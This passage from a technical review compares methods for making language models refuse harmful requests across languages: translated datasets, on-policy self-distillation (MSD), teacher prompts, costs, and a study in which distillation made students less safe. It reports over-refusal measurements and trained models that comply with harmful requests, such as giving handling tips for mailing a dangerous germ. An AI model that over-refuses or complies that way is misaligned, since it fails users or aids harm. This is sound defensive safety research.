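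In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures for African languages. They translated English dialogues and the accompanying safety policies with Google Translate and scored each translation out of 100 with a GPT-based metric. They kept a dialogue and its policy only if both translations scored above 70.

| Language | Dialogue score | Policy score | Pairs kept |
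|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 97.0 | 93.3 | 435 of 435 |
| Ewe | 96.9 | 95.3 | 345 of 345 |
| Hausa | 93.3 | 66.4 | 278 of 468 |
| Yoruba | 92.4 | 54.3 | 144 of 317 |
| Igbo | 92.4 | 42.6 | 98 of 388 |
| Tumbuka | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0 of 261 |

User queries are more like dialogues than formal policies, so these scores are fairly encouraging for every language here except Tumbuka. The Ewe scores are somewhat suspect, however, because a GPT model that is weak in Ewe may miss errors in it, and the four volunteers who helped set the cut-off spoke Swahili, Igbo, Yoruba and Hausa. Each volunteer reviewed only 20 pairs.

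Another cheap check is to show a fluent speaker only the target-language query and ask what it requests. If the answer doesn't match the English version, the developer should correct or drop the pair. This tests whether the student will read the same request that the teacher judges, which is what matters for distillation.

### Keeping translations together

Developers also have to set some queries aside, usually to decide when to stop training. If they split all the translations at random, the Arabic version of a query may end up in the training set and the Bengali version in the validation set. A good validation score could then be due to training on the same request in another language.

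For one experiment, Qin and colleagues split the 2,800 source queries before separating them by language. They put 90% (2,520) in training and 10% (280) in validation, with the same mix of safety issues in each, and kept all translations of a query in the same set.

*AfriGuard* requires a stricter split because several prompts share a scenario. For each scenario, such as a fraudulent charity appeal in a particular city, a model wrote two harmful and two harmless prompts. Azime and colleagues kept all test scenarios out of the training data. The harmless prompts are also useful in training because they help prevent over-refusal.

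### Harms that the English queries leave out

Even perfectly translated queries cover only the harms included in the source-language set. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) avoids this by drawing up 25 categories of harm for each country from that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. *SEA-Guard* (2026) gives food, traditions and local history as examples of sensitive topics that machine-translated data often omit.

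*UbuntuGuard* draws on a collection of 8,091 queries by 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers. Abdullahi and colleagues took a subset of the English queries, had models build policies and dialogues from them, and machine-translated the results. The African-language versions therefore describe local harms without using local wording. Oppong and colleagues' localised prompts, by contrast, use local wording for harms taken from an English dataset.

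*SEA-SafeguardBench* has both local harms and local wording. Native speakers proposed 1,338 cultural topics from seven countries and wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in English and their own languages. A separate set asks for content that encourages people to break local norms or misleads them about those norms. Tasawong and colleagues measured how well models separate harmful prompts from the rest, using the area under the precision-recall curve, on which 100 is perfect. These are GPT-4o's scores:

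| Type of prompt | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| General harms, translated from English | 94.9 | 92.3 |
| Local topics, written by native speakers | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| Requests for content that may break local norms | 65.2 | 59.7 |

Changing the language lowers the score by less than six points, while moving from general harms to local norms lowers it by about 30 points, even in English. Part of that larger drop comes from the labels. Annotators often disagreed about the third type of prompt, for example on whether criticism of the Thai royal family is safe, and the scoring treated these "sensitive" prompts as safe. The score also tends to fall when a set contains fewer harmful prompts.

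Still, the low English score suggests that distillation may fail for these harms, because an English translation can't help a teacher that doesn't recognise the harm in English either. Other local harms, such as the regional sensitivities in IndoSafety, may be easier to teach because models usually recognised them even when they answered the query.

To cover local harms, a developer can have native speakers write the queries first and then translate them into English. Before training, it is worth checking that the model handles each English version safely. If it doesn't, the developer could add a note to the English version explaining the local danger, such as that a product is toxic. This would extend the teacher's privileged context, though Qin and colleagues didn't test it.

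Having a model invent the local scenarios is cheaper, as Azime and colleagues did with Grok 3. Native speakers rated about 99% or more of the scenarios as plausible for nine of the ten languages, but only 84.8% for Wolof, which has the least text on the web of the ten. So the model was least reliable in the language for which a developer would find it hardest to get data by other means.

### The price of the data

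Qin and colleagues priced the GPT-4o answers at $650 for supervised fine-tuning and $1,200 for preference tuning. They priced the data at $450 for SDRRL, an earlier distillation method that translates the model's own English answers into the target languages, and at $0 for MSD.

That zero covers only the purchase of answers, not the queries, their translation, or the computing needed to generate answers during training. XSafety gives a rough idea of the cost of the queries. Proofreading its nine translations of each query cost $3,000, or about $333 per language. At that rate, proofreading the three translations needed for a four-language set would cost about $1,000.

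All three methods use the same queries, so on that estimate the data would cost about $1,000 for MSD, $1,650 for supervised fine-tuning and $2,200 for preference tuning. MSD still saves money, but a much smaller share of the total than a comparison with $0 suggests. Translation rates could also be much higher for a language with few professional translators.

### The price of the computing

On-policy MSD takes longer to train because the student writes answers and the teacher assesses every token. Qin and colleagues measured one epoch, a single pass through the training data, on one 96 GB graphics processor (GPU). They compared MSD with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning.

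| Model | Method | GPU-hours per epoch | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.05 | 63.0 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 1.35 | 80.3 GB |
| Llama 3 8B | MSD | 2.10 | 82.2 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.12 | 64.7 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 1.55 | 81.7 GB |
| Qwen3-8B | MSD | 2.98 | 83.2 GB |

MSD takes twice as long as supervised fine-tuning on Llama and about 2.7 times as long on Qwen. Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the models, since Qwen's answers averaged 458 tokens and Llama's 136. The teacher's share of the work took only about 14 minutes on Llama and 18 on Qwen.

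An extra hour or two on one GPU costs much less than $650 of written answers, but developers rarely train only once. Qin and colleagues searched over two batch sizes and five learning rates. Training Llama for one epoch with every combination would take 21 GPU-hours with MSD and 10.5 with supervised fine-tuning.

They also gave each method the same 30 minutes on one GPU. They saved a copy of the model every five minutes and kept the one with the lowest ASR on the validation queries. The table shows the average ASR over ten languages on MultiJail and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a second set of harmful queries.

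| Model | Method | MultiJail | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.28% | 9.22% |
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | 11.09% | 9.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | MSD | 2.69% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.27% | 20.56% |
| Qwen3-8B | DPO | 20.49% | 19.80% |
| Qwen3-8B | MSD | 10.96% | 9.58% |

Thirty minutes of training covered only about a quarter of an epoch of MSD on Llama, but the ASR on MultiJail was already close to the 2.03% from the main experiment. MSD, the slower method, therefore improved the model more per minute as well as per query.

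The test covers only one time budget, so it can't show which method would perform best after several hours. It also leaves out MPO, a preference method designed for multilingual safety, which was MSD's strongest competitor on Qwen in the main experiment.

A developer could also avoid paying for GPT-4o by generating the answers with an open model. Qin and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-32B, using the same instructions, and trained Qwen3-8B on the answers. The table gives the average ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Qwen3-8B scored 22.08% before this training.

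| Method | Answers from GPT-4o | Answers from Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.00% | 21.45% |
| DPO | 18.90% | 21.28% |
| MPO | 9.08% | 13.04% |

With the local answers, supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely improved on the untrained model. MPO still helped a great deal, so free answers can be useful with a suitable training method. On-policy MSD reached 7.62% without any written answers. Qin and colleagues tried only one local model, and a stronger one might narrow the gap.

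## Setting up the teacher

MSD's teacher and student start as the same model, so the student can learn only from the difference between their prompts. This makes the wording of the teacher's prompt very important.

### One model with two prompts

The student receives only the target-language query, as it would from a real user. The teacher also receives the English version and an instruction to analyse it for anything illegal, harmful or dangerous. The instruction continues: "If unsafe, generate a polite refusal. If safe, answer helpfully." The teacher must also answer in the language of the original query.

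Write x for the target-language query, e for its English version, c for the instruction, and y<t for the part of the answer that comes before position t. The probabilities of the next token a are then:

student: π(a) = p_θ(a | x, y<t)

teacher: q(a) = p_θ₀(a | x, e, c, y<t)

Here p is the language model, θ its weights during training, and θ₀ its initial weights. The student, with weights θ, assigns probability π to token a given the target-language query and the answer so far. The teacher, with weights θ₀, assigns probability q to the same token given the same text plus the English version of the query, e, and the instruction, c. Before training, θ equals θ₀, so any difference between π and q comes from e and c.

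Take the Swahili query "Ninawezaje kuwasha gari la mtu mwingine bila ufunguo?", which means "How can I start someone else's car without the key?" With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token, the probabilities for the first word of the answer might be:

| First word | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Kwanza ("First") | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Samahani ("Sorry") | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| All other words | 0.20 | 0.10 |

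The teacher's answer in off-policy training will probably begin with "Samahani" ("sorry"), while the student's answer in on-policy training will probably begin with "Kwanza" ("first"). The teacher then predicts the word after "Kwanza", and it may still assign a higher probability to "siwezi" ("I can't") than to the start of an explanation.

The on-policy teacher therefore never writes an analysis in English, despite the instruction to do so. Qwen3-8B writes some reasoning before it answers, which is in English in the examples Qin and colleagues print, so the teacher can correct that reasoning. Llama 3 8B writes no reasoning before its answer, so the instruction can only change how the teacher interprets the query.

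### Testing the teacher before training

Qin and colleagues compared each untrained model with the same model under the teacher's prompt. The table shows the average ASR over ten languages.

| Model | MultiJail, untrained | MultiJail, teacher | PKU-SafeRLHF, untrained | PKU-SafeRLHF, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.26% | 5.82% | 19.70% | 6.84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.68% | 5.68% | 22.08% | 5.12% |
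| Llama 2 7B | 22.03% | 0.32% | 21.88% | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.21% | 3.75% | 15.82% | 3.60% |

The prompt makes every model much safer, sometimes safer than it is in English without the prompt. Untrained Llama 3 has an ASR of 2.54% on MultiJail's English queries, and its teacher is nearly as safe across ten languages. Untrained Qwen3-8B has an ASR of 13.65% in English, more than twice its teacher's average, so the instruction to look for harm is probably adding safety that an ordinary English-speaking user wouldn't get.

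This test covers only harmful queries, so a teacher that refused everything would get a perfect score. It also doesn't check the language of the answer. An English refusal of a Bengali query is natural and relevant, so the GPT-4o judge could count it as safe. Llama 2's very low ASR should therefore be interpreted with particular care, because the model tended to reply in English in Deng and colleagues' tests. A developer should also give the teacher harmless queries with alarming wording and check that it answers them in the target language.

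Testing several prompts may be worthwhile. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) scores candidate prompts before training by how much they change the teacher's behaviour. Higher-scoring prompts led to less harmful students at every model size, without more over-refusal. The method also gives the teacher a separate prompt that encourages it to be helpful on harmless queries. MSD uses one prompt for all queries, so the developer doesn't have to label them.

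### The English query, the instruction, or both

Qin and colleagues also trained students on-policy with different parts of the teacher's context. They measured general ability with MMMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages, and MGSM, which has school maths problems in 11.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-8B: MultiJail ASR | Qwen3-8B: MMMLU | Llama 3 8B: MultiJail ASR | Llama 3 8B: MMMLU | Llama 3 8B: MGSM |
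|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.68% | 64.65 | 21.21% | 48.17 | 56.04 |
| English query only | 15.59% | 66.18 | 6.98% | 30.31 | 16.00 |
| Instruction only | 11.59% | 67.19 | 8.00% | 34.56 | 38.62 |
| Both | 10.04% | 66.76 | 2.03% | 48.16 | 58.11 |
| A ready-made refusal | 11.71% | 66.74 | 11.55% | 18.58 | 30.65 |

The full context gave the lowest ASR for both models. On Qwen3-8B, though, the instruction alone achieved most of the improvement on MultiJail, and the English query alone achieved much less. So part of MSD's success comes from a reminder to check for harm, which would probably help in any language, rather than from transfer from English. Adding the English query to the instruction still helps, most clearly on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it cut the ASR from 10.94% to 7.62% on Qwen3-8B and from 10.98% to 1.78% on Llama 3.

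Using only one of the context's two parts also harmed Llama 3. The English query alone cut its maths score from 56.04 to 16.00, while the full context raised it slightly. It isn't clear why, and a developer who changes the prompt should measure general ability again.

### Why a ready-made refusal can do damage

Showing the teacher a written refusal is the safety equivalent of showing it a solved maths problem. When Qin and colleagues tried this, Llama 3's MMMLU score fell from 48.17 to 18.58. Guessing among four options would score about 25, so besides losing any knowledge, the model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many questions.

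They suggest that the refusal may have caused shortcut learning and information leakage. *DemoPSD* (2026) summarises the leakage argument, which comes from Yang and colleagues (2026). Write y* for the hidden answer and y_t for the token at position t. The problem arises when

I(y_t; y* | x, y<t) > 0

The left-hand side is the mutual information, which measures how much the hidden answer y* helps predict the teacher's next token, given the query and the answer so far. If it is above zero, no student can match the teacher exactly, because the student never sees y*. Early in training, the student learns mostly from the useful part of the teacher's guidance. Later, it starts to memorise links between particular queries and their hidden answers.

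Suppose one hidden refusal begins with "Samahani" and another with "Siwezi". The teacher favours whichever word it has been shown, and the student can match the teacher only by memorising which word goes with each query.

MSD's context should be less prone to this. The instruction is the same for every query, so it contains no information about any particular one. The English query varies, but if the translation is accurate, the student could learn everything in it by understanding the target-language version. This argument is weaker for a language the model reads badly. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that information specific to one problem may not transfer reliably to a student that has to work without it.

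Qin and colleagues cite two papers for their explanation. In one of them, *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7B reasoning model 100 maths problems that it usually failed. Without help, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and 182.5 expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "maybe". When it could see the full solution, its answers averaged 1,873 tokens and 8.8 expressions of doubt.

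Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct answers written with or without the solution in view. The untrained model scored 54.79 on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Training on the unaided answers lowered the score to 51.04, and training on the aided answers lowered it to 20.21. The aided answers were just as correct, but they taught the model to write as confidently as if it already had the solution. On-policy self-distillation with the full solution also lowered the AIME24 score, by about 40%. Performance also fell, though by less, when they directly penalised expressions of doubt in another kind of training.

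This is good evidence that a teacher with too much information can teach bad habits, but it doesn't explain Llama 3's collapse very well. Llama 3's answers in MSD training were short, so it had little written reasoning to lose. Qwen3-8B writes out its reasoning, and Kim and colleagues found that its maths got worse when the teacher had solutions. Yet with ready-made refusals in MSD, Qwen3-8B's MGSM score rose from 64.87 to 74.00.

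Other results from Qin and colleagues also count against leakage as the main cause. Giving the teacher only the English query, which contains no answer to leak, hurt Llama 3's maths more than the refusals did. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers, which involves no hidden context, cut Llama 3's MMMLU score to 17.65. Several kinds of training on these queries seem to damage Llama 3 easily, and leakage may have made the damage worse.

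The shortcut might be to refuse everything. That would ruin an exam score, but it should also bring the ASR close to zero, and the ASR was 11.55%. If the model wrote garbled text instead, both scores would get worse, because ASR counts invalid answers. Sorting the failed exam answers into refusals, wrong choices and garbled text would largely show which happened.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) attributes the problem to the teacher. When the teacher's prompt contains a set of safety principles, its answers become short, cautious and similar to one another, and training passes these traits on to the student. The paper also finds that self-distillation fails differently in safety than in tasks with checkable answers, which is another reason not to rely on the maths results. A ready-made refusal could well narrow the teacher's answers in the same way, though that wouldn't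 explain why Qwen3-8B was unharmed.

Showing the teacher an answer seems like a poor choice. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of on-policy self-distillation, describes a study by Kara and Ersoy in which a model shown the reference solution changed its behaviour at every token, including those that were already correct. It also cites Yu and colleagues, who found that extra information helps when it conveys a skill, and that whether the answer it contains is correct matters less. When they used a stronger model as the teacher, showing it the final answer led to a score of 59.5 on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, compared with 63.0 without extra information. Ready-made refusals would also have to be written, which the method otherwise avoids.

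### What other methods show the teacher

A full solution can still help when the student has to work in another language. In COPSD, the method in *Crosslingual On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multilingual Reasoning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the student gets a maths problem in one of 17 African languages, while the teacher also gets the problem and a worked solution in English. Both reason in the target language, unlike in MSD, because the researchers begin the reasoning with a phrase in that language.

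Training used 500 problems translated by Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved in at least one of 12 attempts. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct final answers.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.11 | 9.18 | 15.53 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.20 | 19.36 | 20.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.41 | 19.22 | 23.55 |

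COPSD may avoid some leakage because the student can't copy the wording of an English solution into Twi or Zulu. But all three models are from the Qwen3 family, which also handled ready-made refusals in MSD, so the result doesn't show that a model like Llama 3 would avoid damage. COPSD also didn't help in every language. Qwen3-8B already solved 69.2% of the Swahili problems, and COPSD lowered this to 66.8%.

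In *DuDi*, Payoungkhamdee, Udsa and colleagues (2026) show the teacher a sample answer in one language and ask it to answer in another. For instance, the teacher might see a Thai question with a Thai answer and be asked to reply in Vietnamese. The student gets the Thai question and the request for a Vietnamese reply. Training this way scored 10.1 on a general benchmark of Southeast Asian languages, compared with 9.6 without the sample answer.

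When the teacher's prompt was in English, the score fell to 8.2. This suggests that English instructions don't automatically help a multilingual teacher, but the result may not apply to MSD. The English prompt in *DuDi* presents a sample answer, whereas MSD's gives the model a version of the query that it can judge more safely. The student in *DuDi* was also a very weak model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

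The closest relative of MSD's instruction is a written safety policy. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, had a strong model write harmful requests that violate the policy. The teacher sees the policy and the request, and the student sees only the request. They keep the requests on which the policy changes the model's behaviour most, using the score

s(x) = (average log-probability of the student's answer) − (average log-probability of the teacher's answer)

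where both probabilities are the student's. A high score means that the student strongly prefers its own answer to the one written with the policy in view. The same score could pick out the parallel queries most worth training on, although Qin and colleagues didn't filter theirs this way.

*PolicyAlign* compares the trained student with the untrained model when the policy is in its prompt, which is nearly the same as the teacher. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average failure rate over four safety tests was 31.52% without the policy, 19.29% with the policy in the prompt and 6.95% after training, so the student was much safer than its teacher. It also did better than the teacher on XSTest, where a higher score means fewer harmless requests refused. The student scored 88.8 and the prompted model 85.2, though the untrained model scored 94.4.

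### Chinese instead of English

The source language doesn't have to be English. Qin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B's teacher the query and the instruction in Chinese, which features heavily in the model's training data.

| Source language and training | MultiJail ASR | PKU-SafeRLHF ASR |
|---|---|---|
| English, off-policy | 9.90% | 6.54% |
| Chinese, off-policy | 10.74% | 8.79% |
| English, on-policy | 10.04% | 7.62% |
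| Chinese, on-policy | 11.79% | 9.44% |

Chinese worked, but less well than English. The paper states that it still beat the competing methods, which is true except in on-policy training on PKU-SafeRLHF, where MPO did better, at 9.08%.

This ranking is surprising because untrained Qwen3-8B is safer in Chinese, with an ASR on MultiJail of 6.35%, compared with 13.65% in English. So the language in which a model is safest on its own is not always the best one for the teacher. The teacher also has to follow an instruction and apply its judgement in a third language, and Qwen3-8B may do this better from English. Because only one model was tested, a developer with two plausible source languages should try both and compare the teachers before training.

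### A frozen teacher or a moving one

Some self-distillation methods let the teacher follow the student, so that it benefits from what the student has learned. After each update, they mix a little of the student's weights into the teacher's:

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

The teacher stays frozen when α = 0. With α = 0.05, its original weights make up only about 8% of the mixture after 50 updates, since 0.95^50 ≈ 0.08. Qin and colleagues tried four values of α on Qwen3-8B.

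| α | MultiJail ASR | PKU-SafeRLHF ASR | MMMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 10.04% | 7.62% | 66.76 | 74.04 |
| 0.01 | 12.03% | 6.70% | 65.59 | 69.35 |
| 0.02 | 14.67% | 6.74% | 64.62 | 69.16 |
| 0.05 | 35.49% | 22.24% | 58.46 | 69.24 |

At 0.05, the student became less safe on MultiJail than the untrained model, whose ASR was 21.68%. Slower updates slightly improved the result on PKU-SafeRLHF but worsened all the other results.

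Kim and colleagues also found that a frozen teacher worked better in maths, and describe a feedback loop that could explain this. Training makes the student more confident, updating the teacher with the student's weights makes the teacher more confident, and training on that teacher makes the student more confident still. For safety, there is also little to gain from updating the teacher, because the aim is to copy safe behaviour the model already has.

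### A larger model as the teacher

A developer could also use a larger model from the same family as the teacher, such as Qwen3-32B for Qwen3-8B. It might recognise more kinds of harm and write the target language better, but it takes up more memory. The two models need the same vocabulary because training compares their probabilities token by token. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that distillation works less well when teacher and student reason differently.

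A larger teacher is most attractive when the student is too weak to teach itself. In *DuDi*'s tests with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, a self-distillation method scored 3.6, compared with 8.6 for plain supervised fine-tuning and 9.0 for a standard distillation method with a 3-billion-parameter teacher. The comparison isn't entirely fair to self-distillation, which used an English prompt and a teacher that changed during training. But a model this small probably can't make much use of extra context, whereas the models of 7 or 8 billion parameters in MSD clearly could.

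A larger teacher doesn't help if it is weak in the target language. In Burmese, the 3-billion-parameter teacher used by Payoungkhamdee and colleagues scored only 6.5, and its student scored 4.6. A form of fine-tuning that uses no teacher reached 8.3.

### When the teacher itself fails

If the teacher complies with a harmful request in English, the student will learn to comply with it in Swahili. Qin and colleagues say MSD's success is "strictly bounded" by the teacher's ability to refuse in the source language, and warn that the student may even amplify the teacher's failures.

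The average results don't show so strict a limit. Llama 3's student had an ASR of 2.03% on MultiJail, below its teacher's 3.75%, and *PolicyAlign*'s students were also safer than the prompted models, possibly because occasional failures matter less than consistent ones. If the teacher refuses one kind of request nine times out of ten, its probabilities mostly favour refusal, and the student may learn to refuse almost every time, but the same training teaches the student to comply with requests the teacher refuses only once in ten.

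The teacher's excessive caution doesn't always pass to the student either. In *SafeSteer* (2026), which uses a localised form of on-policy distillation, the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student showed no over-refusal. MSD trains on whole answers, so it may not offer the same protection.

*EOPSA* (2026) supports Song and Zheng's warning about answers that begin badly. It found that guidance from teachers with refusal guidelines in their prompts broke down late in answers that had started unsafely. The guidelines also changed the teachers' style, which diluted the training signal with tokens unrelated to safety.

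For these reasons, an average ASR is not enough to approve a teacher. A developer can test the teacher separately on each of XSafety's safety issues and on any local harms added to the set. If the teacher mostly complies with the queries in a category even when it sees the English version, the developer should keep those queries out of training until the model handles them safely in English.

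## Training on the teacher's written answers

The simplest way to use a teacher is to have it write an answer to every query and fine-tune the student on those answers. The teacher can then be a commercial model that returns text but not token probabilities. This method has made some models answer more harmful requests than before, even though the student is trained only on good answers.

### What a student learns from text alone

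With y for the teacher's answer to query x, and π again for the student's probabilities, fine-tuning lowers

loss = − Σ log π(y_t | x, y<t)

where the sum runs over every token of the answer. The decision to refuse usually falls on the first few tokens, but the formula gives them no extra weight.

Suppose the answer is a 60-token refusal, and the student gives the opening word "Samahani" ("sorry") a probability of 0.1 and each later token a probability of 0.8. The opening word then contributes 2.3 to a total loss of about 15.5, or 15%. If the teacher instead writes a 300-token discussion that starts with the same word, the opening contributes about 3%, and nearly all of the loss comes from the wording of the discussion.

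Measurements on a real model show a similar mismatch. For 500 harmful queries, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* compared the token probabilities of Qwen3-0.6B with those of the same model under a safety prompt. The probabilities differed most in the first ten tokens and much less after about 30, with large gaps at words like "Sure" and "Here" that open a compliant answer. Fine-tuning on refusals that the model had written itself closed some of these gaps but did little to reduce those at other openings, such as "Title", so the model could still give a harmful answer that starts with a heading.

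Training on whole answers also teaches the student the teacher's style. *EOPSA* compared a safety-prompted teacher with its student and classed 71% of the tokens on which they disagreed as unrelated to safety. It attributes the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training to these tokens.

### SDRRL, which translates the model's English answers

An early cross-lingual method of this kind is SDRRL, short for self-distillation from resource-rich languages. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*, designed it to improve general ability, with no particular attention to safety. They started from an English set of instructions with reference answers and proceeded as follows:

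1. Have the model answer each English question itself, and draw equally from its answers and the reference answers.
2. Translate questions and answers into the target language with separate translation software. Discard translations that score below 0.8 on an automatic quality measure or come out in the wrong language.
3. Build four kinds of training pair: both halves in English, both in the target language, and the two mixed combinations.
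4. In the questions, swap words for their dictionary equivalents in the other language, with a 15% chance for each word the dictionary contains. Leave the answers alone.
5. Add a small number of human-translated sentences, as exercises in translation and in completing a sentence, so that the model also practises on natural text in the target language.
6. Fine-tune the model on everything.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this on two 7B models and 14 languages, including Japanese, Slovenian and Indonesian. They report that the models understood and wrote these languages better, with little damage to their English.

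SDRRL is attractive for safety because it turns a refusal the model already gives in English into a training target in Swahili, and it made all four models safer in Qin and colleagues' comparison. Its weak point is the translation software, which is least reliable in the languages where models most need improvement. The 0.8 cut-off helps only where the quality measure is reliable.

### Refusals from o1-mini that made students less safe

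In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took the answers from a stronger model instead. They sent all 28,190 XSafety prompts, in ten languages, to OpenAI's o1-mini and used its replies as training targets. They gave it no instruction to refuse and no English version of the prompt. OpenAI doesn't reveal o1-mini's token probabilities, so the researchers could use only its text.

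The students were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B. Training used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-16 correction to it, the setting they used, needs only 131,072. They trained about 0.5% of the model's parameters, for two passes through the data.

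They tested on MultiJail, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the unsafe rate in percent before and after training. The high-resource column leaves out English.

| Model | All languages | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5 → 13.9 | 8.6 → 9.2 | 10.2 → 13.8 | 20.2 → 20.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 → 21.6 | 2.9 → 16.9 | 5.6 → 24.2 | 7.2 → 25.3 |
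| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 → 8.3 | 2.7 → 4.4 | 6.1 → 7.9 | 8.0 → 14.1 |

Every student's unsafe rate rose after training on the teacher's answers, even though the teacher was safer than any of them. Gemma's rate more than quadrupled.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. Over five runs, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, with little variation, so those increases are real. Llama's increase isn't statistically significant, and the results of its four runs are more complicated. The shares of invalid answers below are 100% minus the other two shares.

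| Llama 3 8B | Safe | Unsafe | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3% | 12.5% | 10.2% |
| Run 1 | 79.2% | 13.9% | 6.9% |
| Run 2 | 71.2% | 11.9% | 16.9% |
| Run 3 | 71.3% | 11.7% | 17.0% |
| Run 4 | 71.8% | 12.0% | 16.2% |

Run 1, the one in the main results, had the highest unsafe rate but also the most safe answers, because fewer answers were invalid. In the other three runs, the unsafe rate fell slightly, but more answers were garbled or off topic. The unsafe rates average 12.4%, although the paper reports 12.73%. On this evidence, training didn't make Llama much more willing to help with harmful requests, but it usually made the model worse at answering.

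Before training, Qwen's unsafe rate in Swahili was low because 87% of its answers were invalid. After training, invalid answers in Swahili and Javanese fell by about 10%, and unsafe answers rose by about the same amount. Qwen had become better at writing these languages, which XSafety doesn't contain, but not at refusing in them. This doesn't fully explain the rise in unsafe answers, since Qwen's unsafe rate also rose in high-resource languages. Llama's invalid answers in Javanese fell by half, but its safe answers rose by 77%.

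Several checks make it unlikely that the result is an accident of the setup. Training all of Gemma's parameters instead of using LoRA still gave an unsafe rate of 19.8%. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes didn't produce a net improvement. The unsafe rate also rose in larger models, from 3.2% to 11.6% for Llama 2 13B, from 4.8% to 11.6% for Gemma 3 12B and from 6.9% to 7.7% for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o judged answers slightly more harshly than people did, marking 150 of 300 as unsafe where people marked 136, but this gap is far too small to explain the increase in Gemma's unsafe rate.

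This result doesn't hold for all written answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's answers to XSafety queries lowered the MultiJail ASR of three of the four models Qin and colleagues tested, including Llama 3. The two papers train models and count failures differently. They also gave the teachers different instructions, as Qin and colleagues told GPT-4o to refuse unsafe questions politely, while o1-mini was not told how to respond.

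### Boundary answers

o1-mini's answers were often long and careful where a plain refusal would have done. Zhang and colleagues call these boundary answers, meaning answers that are technically safe but come close to harmful ones. Such an answer may discuss a sensitive subject in depth, name dangerous things, or work through a multiple-choice question about what is safe. Their definition also includes features such as lists and bullet points, which earlier work had linked to a loss of safety. Length alone doesn't count.

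They had another model, Gemma 3 12B, sort all of o1-mini's answers:

| Type | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (a direct refusal, or no deep engagement with the subject) | 16,115 | 57.2% |
| Boundary | 9,341 | 33.1% |
| Neither, including unsafe and invalid answers | 2,734 | 9.7% |

One of the paper's examples shows how a boundary answer might mislead a student. Asked whether a notorious dictator had any good ideas, o1-mini mentioned a few policies and explained at length why nobody can separate them from his crimes. The trained Gemma model began with a similar condemnation, but then listed his ideas and why they had appealed to people. It copied the teacher's tone and format but lost much of the judgement.

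In another example, a Korean prompt asked about sending a dangerous germ by post. o1-mini refused outright. The trained Llama model noted that the law forbids this, but also offered precautions for handling the germ. An answer like this sounds as caring as a safe one but still helps with the request.

### What the filtering test shows

To test the diagnosis, Zhang and colleagues retrained the students on the simple answers alone. The table gives the unsafe rate on MultiJail and the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

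| Model | Measure | Before training | All answers | Simple answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unsafe rate | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| | GSM8K | 70.43% | 62.62% | 61.49% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unsafe rate | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| | GSM8K | 60.58% | 52.99% | 55.34% |
| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe rate | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |
| | GSM8K | 92.12% | 87.49% | 87.72% |

Llama and Qwen now had lower unsafe rates than before any training. Gemma was much safer than when trained on the unfiltered answers, but its unsafe rate was still more than twice that of the original model. The teacher, the students and the form of training were the same, so this is good evidence that the choice of answers matters.

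It is weaker evidence against boundary answers in particular. The filter also removed the 2,734 answers in the "neither" group, some of which complied with harmful requests. Even a modest number of those could do harm, and the test can't separate their effect from that of the boundary answers. Filtering cut the training set by 43%, so the students' weights probably changed less. A control that removed the same number of answers at random would have shown how much the smaller training set mattered.

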